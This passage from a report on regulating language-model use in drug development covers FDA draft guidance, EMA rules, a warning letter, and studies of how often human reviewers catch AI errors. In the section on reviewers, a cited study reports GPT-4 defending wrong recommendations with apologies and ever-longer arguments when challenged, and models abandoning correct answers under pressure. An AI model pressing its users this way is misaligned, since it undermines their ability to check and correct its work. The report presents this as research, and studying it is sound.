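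The FDA rates a decision's consequence separately from how the company uses the model. A company therefore can't call a dangerous decision minor just because the model plays a small part in it. It can, however, reduce the model risk by relying more on other evidence.

The FDA may ask for more information about a model when its use is riskier. For a high-risk model, this can include the architecture, the training data, and performance on separate test data with confidence intervals. If a person works with the model, the FDA recommends testing the two together instead of the model alone.

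This framework suits predictive models better than language models. Both hypothetical examples have a right answer that somebody can eventually observe, whereas a question such as how to design a trial may have several equally good answers. The FDA also wants companies to specify the data behind any pre-trained model they use. Companies that use a commercial language model usually can't, because the developer keeps those details secret.

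The guidance doesn't cover drug discovery. It also excludes uses that make a company more efficient, such as drafting a regulatory submission, as long as they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

FDA guidance is not binding even when final, and there is no sign that this one is final yet. In March 2026, FDA's own page for the document still carried the label "Not for implementation". The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still called it a draft at the end of June, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* listed it in July as "still pending finalization". On 16 November, the FDA (2026) described advancing a regulatory framework as a key priority, which suggests that the work continues. (That page refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order.)

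Staff changes at the FDA may slow its work on AI. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, the drug centre contact named in the FDA's draft guidance on AI, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the agency-wide AI work.

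### The seven steps for one trial

Suppose a company planning a phase 2 trial of a drug for lung scarring wants a language model to draft the eligibility criteria. The exclusion for drafting probably doesn't apply, because the criteria affect patients' safety and the reliability of the results. The FDA encourages companies that are unsure to ask early.

**Step 1.** The question is "Which people with lung scarring should this trial admit?"

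In step 2, the model receives the phase 1 results, the animal safety studies and the relevant guidance. It drafts a list of criteria with a reason and a source for each. Two doctors and a statistician then edit and approve the list. Nobody uses the model to screen individual patients.

**Step 3.** If the animal studies showed possible signs of liver damage, a trial that failed to exclude people with liver disease could kill someone, so the consequence is high. The model's influence depends on how the doctors work. If they write their own list first and use the model's list only to look for gaps, the model's influence is low and the risk is medium, as with the vials. If they only correct the model's draft, they may not notice what it left out, so the risk is closer to high.

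**Step 4.** The company plans a test in which experts list the safety exclusions that a set of recent trials needed, the model drafts criteria for those trials, and the company counts the omissions. The trials should be newer than the model's training data. The company should also count needless exclusions, such as GPT-4's exclusion of people with HIV from a tuberculosis trial. It then gives the drafts to doctors, some with extra omissions added, and counts how many omissions remain after their review. It sets the acceptable limits in advance.

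The test has to be fairly large. If the model makes no omissions in n independent chances, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A perfect score on 50 necessary exclusions would be consistent with an omission rate of almost 6 per cent, and the company would need a perfect score on 300 to bring the limit down to 1 per cent.

**Step 5.** The company runs the test with the same model version and prompt that it intends to use.

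Step 6 is to report the results and anything that differed from the plan. For example, if the supplier replaced the model halfway through, the report should separate the results from the two versions.

**Step 7.** Suppose the model omitted 12 of the 300 exclusions and the doctors restored nine of them. Three omissions, or 1 per cent, would have reached the protocol. If the company had set a limit of 0.5 per cent, the FDA's draft gives it five options:

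- rely more on other evidence, perhaps by having a toxicologist write the safety exclusions separately
- test the model more rigorously or add data to its development
- add a control, such as a checklist of every organ that the drug harmed in animals
- change the modelling approach
- reject or narrow the use, for example by letting the model draft only the criteria that have nothing to do with safety

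The approval would also go out of date. The FDA wants companies to monitor a model for as long as they use it and to repeat some of the tests if a change affects its performance. AstraZeneca's experience with ChatInvent suggests this could be a regular expense.

### European and international rules

In January 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA agreed on ten principles for good AI practice in drug development. The principles in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) include a clear context of use, validation in proportion to risk, traceable records of data and analytical decisions, and tests of the complete system "including human-AI interactions". They fit on two pages and set no thresholds. According to the FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, developers "can consider" them.

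It is unclear whether the EMA and FDA's common principles for AI extend to drug discovery. The EMA's announcement, reposted in TMF's *EMA and FDA set common principles for AI in medicine development* (2026), describes them as covering every phase from early research onwards, but the principles document lists only the nonclinical, clinical, manufacturing and post-marketing phases.

Europe has gone further on manufacturing. RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* describes a consultation, opened in July 2025, on Annex 22, a proposed addition to the European Union's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Under the draft, companies should not use language models or other generative AI in critical manufacturing tasks, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The draft grouped them with other "probabilistic" models, which can give different outputs for the same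 input. European Pharmaceutical Review reports that language models could still be used in non-critical tasks under the draft.

GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents objected to banning a whole technology and wanted the rules to depend on what a company uses it for. The EMA has been reassessing the ban and held a workshop on the annex in the summer of 2026. In November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the annex as a draft. Scilife, a software vendor, says the EMA's inspectors aim to send a final text to the European Commission by the end of the year.

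Companies must already follow the older manufacturing rules, whatever software they use. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI to write operating procedures, product specifications and production records. BioSpace's *FDA's first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* reports that the company's quality unit had not adequately reviewed these documents. The company had also never validated its manufacturing process, and staff told inspectors that the AI agent's output had not included this requirement. The FDA did not accept this explanation, and Purolea has since stopped making drugs.

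Purolea's AI left out a legal duty, and the staff did not know enough to notice. The AI may not have written anything false about validation. A list of the legal requirements would have helped the staff, but checking each sentence of the AI's documents would not have.

The main international standard for trials is the good clinical practice guideline ICH E6(R3), which regulators and industry adopted in January 2025. It has no separate rules for language models, but its general rules still apply. The sponsor must use qualified people to design the trial, validate computer systems in proportion to their importance, and remain responsible for work that it hands to someone else. A sponsor therefore could not blame a model for a dangerous protocol, just as Purolea could not blame one for a missing procedure.

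The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A target-finding system that a drug company builds for its own scientists would probably qualify. A general chatbot is harder to classify because its developer did not build it only for research. This uncertainty may matter little in practice, since Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) notes that most uses of AI in the life of a medicine fall outside the Act's high-risk requirements.

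| Stage | Rules that apply to a model's output |
|---|---|
| Choosing a target, finding and improving molecules | None specific to AI in drug regulation |
| Preclinical safety | The FDA's draft framework, if the output supports a regulatory decision; existing laboratory standards for formal safety studies |
| Trial design and conduct | Good clinical practice; the FDA's draft framework, if the output supports a regulatory decision |
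| Manufacturing | Good manufacturing practice, which is binding; the FDA's draft framework; draft Annex 22 in Europe |
| Writing the submission | The company is responsible for its content; the FDA's draft framework leaves out drafting that cannot affect safety, quality or study results |

Computer predictions may soon play a larger part in preclinical work. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* describes an FDA rule of September 2026 that counts computer modelling as a form of nonclinical testing, alongside tests in cells and animals. The rule will take effect in February 2027 unless significant objections lead the FDA to withdraw it. The criteria in separate draft guidance from March include relevance to human biology, reproducibility and suitability for the method's particular purpose. A model that predicts liver damage could meet such a standard, but a chatbot's summary of papers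 on liver damage would not qualify because it is not a test.

### Whether to regulate discovery

The usual argument for leaving discovery to companies is that a company that chooses a bad target loses its investment, so it already has a reason to check. It must also test the resulting drug in the laboratory and in animals before giving it to people, and regulators review those results. Requiring a validation file for every brainstorming session would cost a great deal and protect few patients. The EMA took roughly this view in its reflection paper on AI, which it completed after reviewing 1,342 comments, according to Citeline's *EMA Finalizes AI In Medicines Paper After Reviewing 1,342 Comments*. The reflection paper treats discovery as low-risk because poor performance there mainly affects the company.

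A counterargument is that later reviews check different things. Animal studies can show that a dose is probably safe enough to try, but they don't involve re-examining the papers that led the company to gene G. If a model left out the failed mouse experiment on protein X, the drug might pass every safety test and enter a trial with little chance of working. Volunteers would bear the risks of that trial, even though the company would pay most of its cost.

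The EMA's paper offers a sensible compromise in which companies should follow the principles for nonclinical development if their discovery results become part of the evidence they present to regulators. A regulator could apply this narrowly by asking for the original source of each claim that justifies the first trial in patients. There might be only ten or twenty such claims, and reading the papers behind them would take days rather than months. This check would not reveal a good target that the model had wrongly rejected, but that loss is hard for any regulator to prevent.

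### How often reviewers catch errors

Almost all of these rules depend on a qualified person noticing when the model is wrong. People are not very good at finding errors, even when no AI is involved. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) reports a study in which *BMJ* reviewers received several medical papers, each with nine major errors planted in it. The reviewers found fewer than three of the nine in the first paper, on average, and training made little difference.

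In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review a language model's draft replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

A model's mistake can also make an expert less accurate than she would have been alone. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

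Training in the use of AI may not be enough to protect people from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73 per cent overall, compared with 85 per cent for those who received correct advice.

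Evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The task was short and visual, so the study may underestimate how much a deadline affects someone who has to open and read 40 papers.

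The wording of a model's answer also affects how readily people accept it. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, had 404 members of the public answer medical questions with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, participants agreed with it less and got more questions right. Fluent false claims don't include such a warning unless developers arrange for one.

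Reviewers who do suspect a mistake often question the model about it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo et al., 2025) describes what happened when management consultants did this with GPT-4. When they checked facts, pointed out problems and pushed back, GPT-4 often responded with apologies, additional data and longer arguments for its original recommendation. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". They analysed conversations about a business problem with a model from 2023, so their study doesn't show how common the behaviour is in current models.

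A model may defend a wrong answer when challenged, and in experiments models also gave up correct answers under pressure. A reviewer therefore learns little by arguing with the model and would do better to check the source.

None of these experiments involved scientists choosing drug targets. Those scientists would have more time than a doctor answering messages, but their task is harder because nobody yet knows the right answer. In the MAGI study, chemists could not tell which molecules came from the agent.

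### Review practices

After the Purolea letter, Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* advised companies to define who must review and sign each AI-generated document, to validate the outputs by a written procedure, and to keep records showing that reviewers find and fix gaps. The records are the most useful of these, because a signature shows who is responsible, but a doctor can sign and send a draft without checking it.

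A second reader should help if the two work independently. If each reader catches a third of the errors, as the doctors in the messaging study did, two independent readers would catch 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 per cent, and five would catch about 87 per cent. In practice the gain would be smaller because some errors are hard for everyone to spot, and smaller still if the second reader saw the first one's signature and assumed the work was sound.

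A company that records the model version, the prompt and the documents the model retrieved can find out which other projects relied on a faulty version, and could more easily trace a failed programme back to a model's mistake. These records don't catch errors by themselves. Mozi keeps many such records, but its developers did not test whether its human approval points catch errors.

Teams could use the FDA's idea of model risk to divide reviewers' time. One scientist could approve a reading list, while a claim that justifies a new target might need two people to read the original papers separately. This approach is reasonable, but it rests more on common sense than on experiments.

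Asking people to decide before they see the model's answer has better support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar ways of making people think first, using questions about the nutritional content of meals. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations from the AI did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so if a company lets its scientists choose, they might pick weaker ones. In a target review, each scientist could write down their view of the evidence before opening the model's report.

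A company can also measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Suppose it hides 20 false claims in a batch of model-written reports, and the reviewers find 12 of them, along with 30 errors that the model made itself. The reviewers caught 60 per cent of the planted errors. If they caught the same share of the model's own errors, the reports originally contained about 50 of those, and about 20 remain. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the model's own. A nonexistent paper is easy to plant and to find, so the company should also try removing a failed experiment from an otherwise accurate summary.
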